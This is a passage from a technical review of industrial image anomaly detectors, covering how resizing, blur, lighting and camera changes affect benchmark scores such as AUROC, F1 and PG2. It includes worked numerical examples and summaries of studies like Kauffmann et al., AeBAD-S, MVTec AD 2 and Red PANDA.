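Kauffmann and colleagues limited their analysis to the five of 15 MVTec AD categories on which D2Neighbors scored above 0.9 (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood).

A cue spread thinly over an image barely shows in a pixel heatmap, so they also broke the score down by frequency. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. The lowest-frequency pattern is a uniform grey, and the highest-frequency patterns alternate from one pixel to the next. There are as many patterns as pixels, and their weighted sum restores the image exactly.

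Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, had shown how to use such a transform without changing the model. They put the transform and its inverse in front of the model. The two cancel out, so the output stays the same, but layer-wise relevance propagation can stop between them and assign the score to frequencies. One of their examples was an ordinary classifier that recognised a speaker's sex from voice recordings. A heatmap over time was almost uniform wherever the recording was loud. The heatmap over frequencies had peaks between 180 and 200 hertz and at the harmonics above, which is typical of women's voices.

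An image of two pixels is enough to show the calculation for D2Neighbors. It has two patterns, a low frequency where both pixels move together and a high frequency where they move in opposite directions. Suppose a new image differs from a stored one by 0.3 at the first pixel and 0.1 at the second. The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. If Δᵢ is the difference at pixel i, and vₖ is pattern k, the contribution of pixel i at frequency k is

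Δᵢ × vₖᵢ × (Σⱼ vₖⱼ Δⱼ)

With v = (1, 1)/√2 for the low frequency and v = (1, −1)/√2 for the high one, this gives:

| | Low frequency | High frequency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Second pixel | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column is the ordinary heatmap and the bottom row is the breakdown by frequency.

On the real images, the ordinary heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background, mostly at high frequencies. The defects showed up mainly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, the detector responded to the border of the bottle, the printing on the capsule, specks on the pill, the stripes of the wood and the individual hairs of the toothbrush. The frequency breakdown was an average over defective images only, so it doesn't show whether the high-frequency score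 was just as large for good products.

### Changing the resizing method

MVTec AD photographs are larger than 224 by 224 pixels, so a program has to shrink them. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new pixel, which preserves the noise. Antialiased resizing takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, which smooths the noise. Kauffmann and colleagues built their detectors with nearest-neighbour images, then tested them on antialiased versions of the same photographs to simulate a software change after deployment.

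D2Neighbors' average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and its false negative rate rose from 4% to 26%. The experiment also included versions of D2Neighbors that sum absolute differences or fourth powers instead of squares, as well as PatchCore, which compares features of image patches. The table gives F1 before and after the change.

| Detector | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
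| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.85 |

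The version with absolute differences lost the most, and the one with fourth powers lost the least. Higher powers give small differences less weight relative to large ones. A pixel that differs by 0.5 counts 25 times as much as one that differs by 0.02 with absolute differences, 625 times as much with squares and about 390,000 times as much with fourth powers.

The starting scores are about what a program would get by flagging every image, because most MVTec AD test images are defective. The standard test set has 109 defective capsules and 23 good ones, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.90. For pills, with 141 defective and 26 good, it would give 0.92. D2Neighbors scored 0.91 and 0.92. If the scores cover the whole test set, an F1 of 0.92 with 4% of defects missed implies that the detector flagged roughly half of the good products. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it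 suggests that D2Neighbors did not separate good products from defective ones well even before the change.

### Why cleaner images can hide a defect

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. A colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that every value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, in the stored images as well as the new ones. The variances add up, so noise contributes about

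150,528 × (0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 120

to the squared distance between two otherwise identical images. A defect adds another 60, for a total of 180, and the factory has set the threshold at 160.

Then antialiasing halves the noise in new images to 0.01, as averaging four equally weighted pixels would. The stored images keep their old noise, so the noise's contribution to the score drops to 150,528 × (0.02² + 0.01²) ≈ 75. The defective product now scores 135 and passes inspection, although its image is less noisy.

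| | Good product | Defective product |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 120 | 180 |
| New images antialiased | 75 | 135 |
| New and stored images antialiased | 30 | 90 |

The defective product scores 60 more than the good one in every row, so the AUROC in this example would be 1.0 throughout. The noise raised the defective product's score above the threshold but did not help distinguish it from a good product. After the change, any threshold between 75 and 135 would repair the detector, and the factory could find one by scoring a batch of good products. Resizing the stored images again without also lowering the threshold would make the problem worse.

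Kauffmann and colleagues do not explain how they set their threshold, but they attribute the misses to lower anomaly scores, which implies that they kept it fixed. They report no AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the loss a new threshold would recover, though others could check this with their public code.

Recalibration may not recover all of the lost F1. With fourth powers, the noise in the example adds only about 0.3 to the score, while a defect made up of 240 values that each differ by 0.5 adds 15. Halving such faint noise should hardly matter, yet the F1 of the fourth-power version fell by 0.08. Antialiasing must also have weakened something larger, such as sharp edges or hairs. If that was part of the defect, the scores of good and defective products will be closer together.

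Setting a new threshold also requires someone to know that the images have changed. A simple precaution, based on the two-sided test from 2019, is to treat a sudden drop in the average score, such as from 120 to 75 overnight, as suspicious, even though the lower scores make every product look more normal.

### What the blur layer removes

Kauffmann and colleagues proposed blurring every image with an 11-by-11-pixel Gaussian filter before it reaches the detector, in both training and use. With this blur, D2Neighbors had an F1 of 0.94 on the original images and 0.93 on the antialiased ones, and PatchCore had 0.97 and 0.96. The resizing method also had almost no effect on the other two versions of D2Neighbors once the images were blurred.

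The improvement on the original images suggests that fine detail had been making detection harder, since removing a useful cue should have lowered F1. The result is more consistent with noise making the detector vulnerable to changes in equipment than with the detector using noise to find defects.

PatchCore's results on toothbrushes are harder to explain. This category accounts for about three-quarters of PatchCore's average loss but has only 42 test images. The researchers suggest that antialiasing weakened the thin bent hairs that make a toothbrush defective, so PatchCore's features no longer captured them. But blurring should weaken thin hairs even more, and with blurring PatchCore scored 1.00 on the original toothbrushes and 0.98 on the antialiased ones. A mismatch between the training and test images seems a better explanation, since blurring makes the two much more alike.

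The blur could still erase some defects. Suppose, for simplicity, that it replaces each pixel with the plain average of the 121 pixels around it. Independent noise then contributes 1/121 as much to a squared distance, and a long crack one pixel wide contributes 1/11 as much. In the example, the noise drops from 120 to about 1, and the crack's contribution drops from 60 to about 5.5. The crack stands out better against the noise, but wood grain and other coarse differences between good products survive the blur, and 5.5 may be too little to stand out against those. A pit the size of a single pixel is reduced as much as the noise. A Gaussian filter is gentler because it gives more weight to the centre, but it still weakens pits most, then thin cracks, then broad stains.

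The published F1 scores do not separate defects by width, so they can't show whether the blur made the detector miss any thin cracks. The MVTec AD masks would make that comparison possible. The researchers also chose the remedy after studying these five categories and tested it on the same five, where defects were strongest at middle frequencies. A product whose typical defect is a hairline crack would be a tougher test.

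### The detector's structure or its images?

As in their 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues blame the structure of the detectors more than the data. They argue that anomaly detectors lack the frequency filtering that networks acquire when they learn from labels. The comparison of powers supports their emphasis on structure, since the same images led to losses from 0.08 to 0.19 depending on how D2Neighbors adds up differences.

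More varied training images would not necessarily help D2Neighbors either. If the detector in the example stored both noisy and antialiased versions of every good product, the closest match for a good product would be at a distance of 75 with the old resizing and 30 with the new. The gap would still be 45, so a fixed threshold would still be a problem.

The contrast with learning from labels is less convincing. PatchCore lost 0.07 even though it takes its features from a network trained on labelled photographs, and the industrial experiments include no ordinary classifier for comparison. The training images contained the noise only because they had been resized with a crude method, so preparing them differently would have prevented this particular failure.

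### Mismatched resizing in real software

The experiment simulated a change in resizing, but real software can produce similar changes. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) compares the resizing functions of several common image libraries and finds that Pillow's antialiases consistently. *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained Models*, a PyTorch forum thread, quotes a warning in the torchvision documentation that such differences may significantly affect a network's performance. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark that does not cover anomaly detectors, also identifies JPEG decoding and colour conversion as steps that can differ between training and deployment.

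Anomalib, an open-source library of anomaly detectors, is a more direct example. At least one version of its code can switch off antialiasing when a user exports a detector to ONNX, a common deployment format, because ONNX did not support it. According to Anomalib's documentation, exported preprocessing may cause small differences in predictions.

Here the detector learns from smooth images and then receives noisier ones, the reverse of the change in the experiment. In the example, good products would score 30 before export and 75 afterwards, so a detector with a threshold of 70 would flag all of them. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, in which the researchers' own institute describes the study, also notes that either more or less noise can make an anomaly detector fail.

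## Tests under changed lighting, cameras and backgrounds, 2023 to 2026

The resizing experiment changed only the software that prepared the images, but lamps, camera positions and backgrounds can also change in a factory. A standard MVTec AD score is weak evidence of how well a detector handles those changes, because the training and test photographs show each product under the same conditions. In 2023 researchers began testing defect detection under varied conditions. All the results below come from test sets, some of which contain photographs of real production defects.

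### Artificial corruptions of MVTec AD

The easiest way to change the conditions is to alter existing photographs. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) trained detectors on the ordinary MVTec AD images and tested them on four altered copies of the test set, with changed brightness, changed contrast, blur or random noise. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 products, on a scale from 0 to 100.

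| Detector | Original | Brightness | Contrast | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 70.0 | 55.2 | 50.1 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| f-AnoGAN | 75.7 | 48.4 | 49.3 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| KDAD | 85.5 | 83.8 | 64.0 | 84.2 | 82.0 |
| RD4AD | 98.6 | 96.5 | 94.1 | 98.9 | 90.1 |

Deep SVDD scores an image by its distance from a centre in feature space, and f-AnoGAN uses a generative model of normal images. KDAD and RD4AD each train a student network to reproduce a fixed teacher network's features on good products, then treat a mismatch between the two networks on a new image as anomalous.

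RD4AD, the best of the four, lost most under noise. Its AUROC fell to 90.1, meaning that it scored a good product as more anomalous than a defective one in about 10% of pairs, compared with 1.4% before. Blur did not lower its AUROC. f-AnoGAN dropped below 50, worse than random scoring, on every altered copy. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) later reported a drop of 18.58% for PatchCore with noise added to MVTec AD, so memory banks are vulnerable as well.

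These corruptions were of medium strength. When Cao and colleagues raised the contrast corruption to its two highest levels, RD4AD and two of its variants lost about 30 to 35% of their AUROC, while a detector the team designed for changed conditions lost about 5%. A strong enough corruption can hide the defect from people too, so a drop at those levels need not mean the detector was using the wrong features.

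### Aero-engine blades from a new angle

In *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) photographed aircraft engine blades, or full-size replicas, under different real conditions, because altered copies of images can only imitate a new lamp or camera. Inspectors look at such blades through small openings in the engine, and the view and lighting depend on the opening's position. Part of the dataset AeBAD, called AeBAD-S, has 521 training images of single good blades and 1,639 test images in four sets. One set matches the training conditions, and the others have a new background, new lighting or new camera positions that mirror the old ones.

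| Detector | Same | Background | Lighting | Camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| RD4AD | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| NSA | 66.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| MMR | 85.6 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

New camera positions lowered PatchCore's AUROC by 15 points and RD4AD's by 10.5, but new lighting and backgrounds hardly affected either. Some of this robustness probably comes from the pretrained features. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, note that PatchCore takes its features from the middle levels of its network, which makes it more robust to changed data but worse at finding small defects. The training images also had black, grey and blue backgrounds, so PatchCore's memory bank already contained some variety.

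NSA did much worse with a new background, dropping to chance. It learns to separate good images from ones with artificial defects, which it makes by blending in pieces of other images. Zhang and colleagues found that most of these defects ended up in the background, because the blades vary in size and position. Their own detector, MMR, learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Among the three detectors that use pretrained features, its performance fell least with new camera positions.

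AeBAD-S is also hard for reasons unrelated to the changed conditions. PatchCore scored 75.2 under the training conditions, well below its near-perfect score on MVTec AD. Detection depends heavily on the type of damage. In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tested a detector that compares image patches with their nearest normal match. Over all four test sets, the detector's AUROC was 0.89 for blades broken by foreign objects but only 0.54 for blades damaged by hot gas. If the test sets contain different mixtures of damage, part of the difference in scores between them is unrelated to lighting or camera position.

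*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score on AeBAD-S, 91.0. Its method filters out feature changes due to lighting and background. It scored 95.6 with new backgrounds and 90.6 under the original conditions, which fits the suspicion that the sets are not equally hard. In the same comparison, the detector Dinomaly scores 99.7 on MVTec AD and 80.3 on AeBAD-S. This 19-point gap shows that the older benchmark predicts the newer one poorly, but it can't be attributed to changed conditions alone, because the product and the defects also differ.

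### Ranking failures and threshold failures

Zhang and colleagues found that every detector they tested gave undamaged areas higher scores under changed conditions, causing many false alarms. Yet PatchCore's AUROC barely changed when only the lighting did. Both can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and scores can rise past a threshold without changing order, as in the earlier lamp example.

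Suppose a detector scores three good and three defective products, and the factory has set the threshold at 35. The table shows three ways a new lamp could affect the scores.

| Situation | Good products | Defective products | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lamp | 10, 20, 30 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
| New lamp raises every score by 30 | 40, 50, 60 | 70, 80, 90 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
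| New lamp causes glare on two good products | 10, 45, 55 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 |
| New lamp lights only the last product of each kind | 10, 20, 60 | 40, 50, 90 | 0.78 | 1 of 3 |

If all the anomaly scores rise by the same amount, the result is a threshold failure, which the factory can repair by raising the threshold to 65. Glare causes a ranking failure, in which some good products score higher than some defective ones, so recalibration won't help. A threshold of 40 catches every defective product but flags two good ones, and any threshold high enough to pass all the good products misses two defective ones. Better features or a better lamp might help.

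In the last row, the new lamp again adds 30, but only to the scores of one good and one defective product. AUROC is perfect under each lamp separately but 0.78 on the mixed set, because the good product under the new lamp scores higher than two defective ones under the old lamp. AUROC can therefore fall on a mixed test set even when the ranking under each lamp is intact, and a separate threshold for each lamp would solve this problem. A fall on a test set with only one condition always means that the ranking has become worse.

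Muhamath tested a baseline detector on MVTec AD bottles, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. On the original images, it ranked every defective bottle above every good one. When he added noise to the images of both good and defective bottles, its AUROC dropped to 0.73. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the good bottles in the original images, it flagged all of them after noise was added. Raising the threshold would stop these false alarms but wouldn't restore the ranking. Bottles seem to be an unusual case, though, because the average AUROC on four other products was 0.989 without noise and 0.988 with it.

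### Real changes and real production data

RobustAD, a benchmark that Pemula and colleagues published in 2025, also records real changes in imaging conditions. Pemula and colleagues caution that a detector that withstands simulated changes may still fail under real ones, according to Efe and Temizel (2026) in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. For example, software darkens a photograph by multiplying every pixel by the same number, whereas a dimmer lamp also makes the image noisier and may light the product unevenly.

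Baitieva and colleagues, of the car-parts supplier Valeo and Intel, were concerned with the defects in test images as well as the lighting. Many of the usual test images show defects that researchers made in a laboratory, and most recent datasets have only four or five types. VAD, a dataset of 5,000 images of one product, has more than 20 types of defect from real production. They compared eight detectors on VAD and seven other datasets. They also avoided some practices that make a detector look better than it is, such as choosing the training stage with the best test score, or cropping the edges of images, where a real defect could be.

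The table gives AUROC and then PG2 for three detectors. PG2, a measure from industry, is the share of good parts that a detector passes when its threshold lets through 2% of the defective ones.

| Detector | BTAD (three industrial products) | SensumSODF (pills) | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 95.5 / 67.3 | 93.2 / 45.0 | 88.0 / 16.5 |
| RD4AD | 94.3 / 67.7 | 91.9 / 36.3 | 84.7 / 20.1 |
| GLASS | 90.9 / 45.5 | 95.5 / 54.7 | 79.2 / 10.3 |

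Despite a decent AUROC of 88.0 on VAD, PatchCore would clear only 165 of 1,000 good parts with its threshold set to catch 98% of defects, leaving people to check the other 835. RD4AD has a lower AUROC but would clear 201. None of the eight detectors reached 30% on VAD by this measure, called PG2. The scores are low because PG2 depends on the hardest defects, and catching enough of them requires a threshold so low that it also flags most good parts.

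GLASS has a published AUROC above 99.9 on MVTec AD but 79.2 on VAD. This drop is evidence that MVTec AD is too easy, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to changed conditions, because VAD shows a different product with different defects. To measure that sensitivity, Baitieva and colleagues ran a separate test that applied a random change to each production image. The test resembles the last row of the six-score example, where old and new conditions occur in the same test set.

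### MVTec AD 2 and the VAND challenges

MVTec AD 2, by Heckler-Kram and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled experiment with real lighting. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset's eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Several are hard to photograph because they are transparent, reflective, or heaped so that they partly hide one another.

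Two of the dataset's three test sets are private. Researchers can download the images, but only the organisers' server has the ground-truth masks, which makes it hard to tune a detector to them. The first private set has the same lighting as the training images. The second shows the same scenes under a mixture of lighting seen and not seen in training, so a difference between the two results can't come from different defects.

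The VAND workshop, part of a large annual computer-vision conference, used MVTec AD 2 for its industrial challenge in 2025 and 2026. The challenge ranked entries by pixel-level F1, the Dice overlap between the flagged pixels and the ground-truth defect mask, on a scale from 0 to 100. In 2025, successful teams often adjusted their method to each product. SuperAD, for example, used labelled test images to choose a separate threshold for each product. The 2026 rules required one architecture and one set of settings for all eight products.

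| Detector | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (baseline) | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| EfficientAD (baseline) | 15.4 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8 | 43.2 | 4.6 |
| ASEG (2025) | 47.5 | 44.49 | 3.01 |
| RoBiS (2025) | 51.00 | 46.52 | 4.48 |
| ISVL (2025) | 53.81 | 51.43 | 2.38 |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.42 | 54.35 | 3.07 |

SuperADD, an entry in the 2026 challenge, has the best scores in this comparison, 57.42 under regular lighting and 54.35 under mixed lighting. ISVL led in 2025. Roming and colleagues compare SuperADD with the top four entries from 2025 but not with other entries from 2026, so the table doesn't show who won the 2026 challenge.

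The difference column alone is a poor guide to robustness. PatchCore lost only 0.3 points because its score was already close to zero. EfficientAD lost about half its score, and SuperADD about a twentieth. The mixed set also includes images with familiar lighting, so the loss on the unfamiliar images alone is probably larger than the table shows.

Scores on some of the eight products fell by much more than the average of three points. On fabric, RoBiS fell from 87.46 to 73.37, while SuperADD fell only from 88.47 to 86.14. On cans, SuperADD fell from 11.59 to 0.38, so it found almost nothing under mixed lighting. Its score on rice rose slightly.

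F1 depends on labelling every pixel as normal or defective, so it falls when a detector ranks pixels poorly or uses an unsuitable threshold. SuperADD sets its threshold using defect-free training images that it keeps out of the memory bank. If an unfamiliar lamp raised all the scores, SuperADD would flag too many pixels even if the defects still scored highest. We can't determine from the published F1 figures how much of the loss a new threshold would recover. An unsuitable threshold may also partly explain PatchCore's figure of 3.7.

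Lighting is no longer the main difficulty for the best entries. SuperADD falls more than 42 points short of a perfect score under the lighting it was built for, and loses another three under mixed lighting. According to Roming and colleagues, it often fails to detect thin scratches on metal, single hairs in fruit jelly and missing parts, such as pieces broken off wall plugs.

### Missing parts in darker and smaller images

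A product can be defective because a part is missing or misplaced, even if every visible part looks normal. Researchers call these defects logical anomalies and usually study them on MVTec LOCO, a dataset of five products whose defective examples include a breakfast box with the wrong fruit and a bag with too few screws. In October 2026, Efe and Temizel tested whether detectors that do well on these images still do well when the lighting or camera distance changes.

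The researchers simulated changes in the test images by reducing brightness by 20, 40 or 60%, or by shrinking the whole picture by 5, 10 or 15% while keeping every part visible. They randomly gave each image one of these six changes or none, then calculated one AUROC for the mixed set. They repeated the random assignment 100 times and averaged the results. They also calculated the AUROC for each change separately, which distinguishes a ranking failure within one condition from a failure that appears only when conditions are mixed.

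| Detector | Unaltered images | Average of the six changes | Mixed set | Lost within a condition | Lost by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

CSAD and SALAD started with nearly equal AUROCs and ended with similar ones, but their scores fell for different reasons. Most of CSAD's drop occurred within single conditions, so new thresholds could recover only a small part of it. Most of SALAD's drop came from pooling images taken under different conditions, so its AUROC might return to about 86 if a factory recorded the lighting and camera distance and set a separate threshold for each combination. That figure is probably too high, because SALAD uses a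 map of the product's components, and Efe and Temizel had to take the maps from the unaltered images.

The split is approximate because the mixed set also contains unaltered images. With seven equally likely conditions, only about one pair of images in seven shares a condition, so the mixed AUROC mostly compares images from different conditions. It is a suitable measure for a factory where conditions vary from one product to the next and nobody records them, but it would underestimate a detector's performance in a factory that changes its lamp once a year and recalibrates afterwards.

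Small changes sometimes caused large drops in performance. Shrinking the image by 5% reduced CSAD's AUROC from 97.7 to 74.7. As with the blades, PatchCore was less affected by changes in lighting than by changes in geometry. It scored 72.7 when images were 60% darker and 57.3 when they were 15% smaller.

The detector whose performance fell least is an ordinary classifier, trained to tell good images from artificial anomalies that an image editor made from them. It did worse than CSAD and SALAD on unaltered images, so a factory that keeps its lamps and cameras fixed might still prefer one of those. The classifier has not been tested under real changes.

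Machine-sound monitoring has the same problem with mixed conditions. The DCASE challenge, an annual competition in analysing sounds, includes a task in which detectors are trained on the sounds of healthy machines and must then flag faulty ones. Since 2021 its organisers have included recordings made under changed conditions, such as a different machine speed or other background noise. In 2022 they stopped telling entrants which condition a test recording came from, so a detector had to use a single threshold for all of them. Entrants therefore could not use the repair that would help SALAD. The restriction is realistic, since a factory may not log every change in background noise.

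### When training includes the test conditions

A developer who knows that a benchmark darkens its images can darken the training images too. According to Efe and Temizel, Pemula and colleagues warn that this leaks the test conditions into training. The detector may then do well because it was trained on those changes, and its score is no longer evidence of how it handles changes that nobody anticipated.

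Researchers have handled overlap between training alterations and test conditions in different ways. Cao, Zhu and Pang left out changes in brightness and contrast when they trained rival methods on altered versions of MVTec AD, because both occurred in their test. Efe and Temizel trained their classifier once with changes in brightness and size and once without, and based their claims about robustness on the second version, which is the one in the table. The first version scored 94.1 on the mixed set and the second 92.5, but the first also scored higher on unaltered images, 94.9 to 93.2. So the overlap improved accuracy in general and did little for robustness. Both versions did train on blurred and noisy images, which may have helped.

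SuperADD's training randomly changes image intensity by up to 20% either way to prepare the detector for different lighting. This is sensible because the challenge is about lighting, and a factory that expects its lamps to fade could do the same. SuperADD's small drop in performance under mixed lighting therefore shows that it can handle a change its designers expected, but it is little evidence that the detector could handle a tilted camera.

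### What a fall says about earlier successes

A detector's AUROC can collapse under a new lamp even if the detector never used the old lighting to find defects. If every photograph in the original test has the same lighting, the lighting can't help to rank the images. A flickering lamp may later upset the ranking by adding a different amount to each score.

The fall in performance shows that the detectors are sensitive to a nuisance factor, but none of the experiments above shows that their earlier successes depended on lighting. MVTec AD 2 provides part of what is needed to test this, because it shows the same defects under more than one kind of lighting. However, a detector could miss a scratch under a new lamp simply because the scratch reflects less light, not because the detector had relied on the original lighting.

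The features that help a detector find real defects can also be the ones that make it sensitive to lighting and background. *NFAD* altered the lighting and background of good images and recorded the directions in which their features moved. On AeBAD-S, these directions accounted for 58% of the squared difference between the average defective patch and the average normal one, compared with about 4% expected for the same number of random directions. A detector that uses such features to find damage will also react to a change in lighting, and removing everything that reacts to lighting risks removing some of the evidence of damage.

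## Attempts to teach a detector what to ignore and what to look for

Normal examples show a detector what good products look like, but not which departures from them matter. If every training photograph shows a grey casing under the same lamp, a yellow stain and a yellower lamp are both new, and the detector can't learn from the photographs that only the stain is a defect. Averaging several detectors, as Kauffmann and colleagues did in 2020, doesn't add this information. The blur layer they proposed in 2024 adds some, because using it assumes that the finest detail is irrelevant. Each remedy below also supplies such information, and each can hide defects if the information is wrong. The results are for anomaly detectors, apart from a classifier used for comparison, and all come from stored data except those of one robot trial.

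### Why richer features can make detection worse

A larger network, which records more about each image, may not solve the problem. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) argues that adding more detail eventually makes detection worse.

Their mathematical model describes each example by d independent attributes, such as the hardness, size and weight of a stone. Among normal examples, every attribute has mean 0 and variance 1. An anomaly differs only in the first attribute, which has mean Δ instead of 0. The detector has no information about which attribute matters, so its score is the squared distance from the centre:

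s(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ²

Normal examples score d on average, with a standard deviation of √(2d). An anomaly scores Δ² more on average, however many attributes there are. Irrelevant attributes therefore add scatter without adding any signal. For large d, the share of anomalies that the detector flags exceeds the share of normal examples it flags by about

Δ² / √(4πd) × exp(−y²/2)

where y is how far the threshold lies above the normal average, in standard deviations. Quadrupling the number of attributes halves this advantage.

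Suppose Δ is 3 and the threshold flags 5% of normal examples. With only the relevant attribute, the detector catches 85% of the anomalies. With 10 attributes it catches about half, with 100 it catches 16%, and with 10,000 about 6%, which is hardly better than flagging examples at random. The irrelevant attributes lower the detection rate just by varying among normal examples, even with no change of lamp or camera.

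*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) states that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. However, nobody knows in advance which attribute will be anomalous.

The model is very simple. Features in a real network are correlated, so 10,000 of them contain far fewer than 10,000 independent sources of variation. Reiss and colleagues expect the principle to hold for more complicated data but leave the question open. They do not analyse autoencoders.

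They illustrate the effect with the Pima dataset, which has eight medical attributes for people with and without diabetes. The detector stored data from healthy people and scored each new person by the distance to the nearest stored examples. As the researchers added attributes in order of relevance, the detector's AUROC rose up to the fourth attribute and fell with each one after. A user with data only from healthy people would not know this order.

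For images, they used computer-generated cars and photographs of faces. In each test, one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, was normal and all other values were anomalous. They scored the images by nearest-neighbour distance, then trained a linear classifier on the same features with labelled anomalies. The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100 for features from a network trained on ImageNet.

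| Attribute that makes an image anomalous | Nearest-neighbour distance | Linear classifier with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Camera height (cars) | 79.5 | 88.6 |
| Facial expression | 57.2 | 82.3 |
| Hair colour | 56.9 | 84.5 |
| Beard style | 57.6 | 91.5 |

The features contain a lot of information about beards, but this information has little effect on the distance measure because the faces also differ in many other ways. A new car model is easy to detect, probably because ImageNet training trains a network to distinguish kinds of objects.

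This evidence supports the theory less strongly than it appears to. The linear classifier was trained on labelled anomalies, so some of its advantage comes from the labels and would exist with any features. The image experiments also don't test whether adding features makes a fixed detector worse. Only the Pima example does, and it has eight attributes.

To guide a detector, Reiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise the values of one attribute in the normal images, then used the network's features to detect anomalies. In the test, one value of that attribute was anomalous and the others were normal.

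| Images | No guidance | Right attribute | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 76.2 | 83.3 | 64.3 |
| Faces (angle, identity, expression) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 76.0 |
| Faces (hair, beard) | 54.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

On the first two sets of images, detectors performed worse with wrong guidance than with none. A user who knows exactly which attribute to watch may not need an anomaly detector, so most of the remedies rely on information that is easier to supply, such as what to ignore.

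### Ignoring a labelled factor

*Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) requires a label on every normal training image giving the value of one nuisance factor, such as which camera took it. These labels can be easy to get. A factory usually knows which camera took each image, and the general-purpose model CLIP could tell photographs of shoes from sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

Their method starts with a network trained on ImageNet and adjusts it so that its output, a code f(x), contains as little as possible about the labelled factor. The main part of the training objective is

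log Σ exp(sim(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)))

where sim measures how similar two codes are, and the sum covers only pairs of images with the same label. Minimising it pushes photographs away from other photographs, and sketches away from other sketches, until each group is spread evenly over the same sphere. The position of a code then gives no clue to whether the image was a photograph or a sketch.

A network could satisfy this objective with codes that have little to do with the shoe. Two further terms discourage this. One trains the network to give similar codes to slightly altered versions of the same image. The other trains a second network to rebuild the image from its code and its label. Since the label already identifies the image as a sketch, the code can be used to describe the shoe. The anomaly score of a new image is the distance from its code to the nearest code in the training set.

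To test the method, Cohen and colleagues left some harmless combinations out of the training set. With the cars, for example, each camera angle had one model that the detector never saw from that angle. They then measured three things, all as AUROC:

- how well the score separates true anomalies from all normal images
- how often an unfamiliar combination scores higher than a familiar one, where 0.5 is ideal
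- how well the score separates true anomalies from unfamiliar combinations

| Images | Method | Anomalies against normal | Unfamiliar against familiar | Anomalies against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Plain ImageNet features | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars | Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| Small objects | Plain ImageNet features | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| Small objects | Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
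| Shoes | Plain ImageNet features | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Shoes | Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

Red PANDA's benefit was clearest on the small objects. Plain features usually gave an unfamiliar camera angle a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, and Red PANDA nearly eliminated this. On the shoes, it detected slippers, the true anomaly, much better than plain features did, but it was more likely to raise false alarms on unfamiliar combinations.

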